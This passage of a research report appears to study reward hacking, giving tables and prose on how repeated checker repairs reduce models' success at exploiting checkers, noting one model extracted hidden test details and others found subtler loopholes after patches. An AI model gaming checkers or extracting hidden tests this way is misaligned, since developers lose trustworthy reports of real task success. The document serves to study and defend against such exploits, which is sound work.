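| Checker separated | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Each round of repairs lowered the attack success rate, but the reductions quickly became smaller. With the checker visible, the first two rounds each lowered the rate by almost ten percentage points, and the last five by less than one point each. At that final pace, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds. With the checker hidden, the last ten rounds together lowered the rate by one point.

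A policy in training normally can't read its checker, so the lower figures are the more natural comparison. But a policy can learn things about the checker from thousands of rewarded and unrewarded attempts that it couldn't learn from one, and GPT-5.6 Sol has already extracted details of hidden tests. On KernelBench, repairs again cut Opus 5's success rate to 0% when the checker was hidden, but Opus 5 succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read the checker. A 0% success rate can therefore mean that the attacker hasn't found the remaining flaws.

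The evidence is mixed on whether stronger attackers overcome repairs more easily. When the checker was visible, the Terminal Bench repairs cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate by about half (from 83.3% to 40.2%) and Opus 5's by only about a third. When the checker was hidden, the repairs cut Gemini's success rate by 65% and Opus 5's by 83%.

The defender's best advantage seems to be information. When Zeng and colleagues stopped Luna from reading the checker during its own attacks, the repairs were much weaker. Opus 5's attacks with the checker visible then succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% when Luna had been able to read it. Searching for new attacks after each repair also worked better than collecting up to 15 attacks and repairing everything at once, which left Opus 5's success rate at 72.5% or higher. Repairs still had to be checked against honest work, because without those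 checks honest success dropped to 71.2%, while cheating fell only slightly further, to 57.5%.

Some repairs change only the form of an exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) had models search for loopholes in simulated rules on subjects such as drug patents and credit cards, then patched the rules over 100 rounds. The models found most of the highest-scoring exploits early, but they kept finding new loopholes, which became subtler. Many patches banned an exploit's wording but left its mechanism intact.

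Developers already use this kind of search in commercial training. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi had a dedicated agent attack its training environments and reran it after each round of fixes until it found no exploits in any environment. That result depends on the agent's ability, and Xiaomi kept auditing the environments during training. AI-assisted searches for bugs in Lean's kernel likewise help whoever runs them first.

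A developer training its most capable model has no stronger model to test the checker with in advance. It could instead use recent versions of the policy as attackers and keep repairing the checker during training. Zeng and colleagues propose such ongoing repairs but have not yet tested whether the repairs keep pace with a policy that is learning from the same checker.
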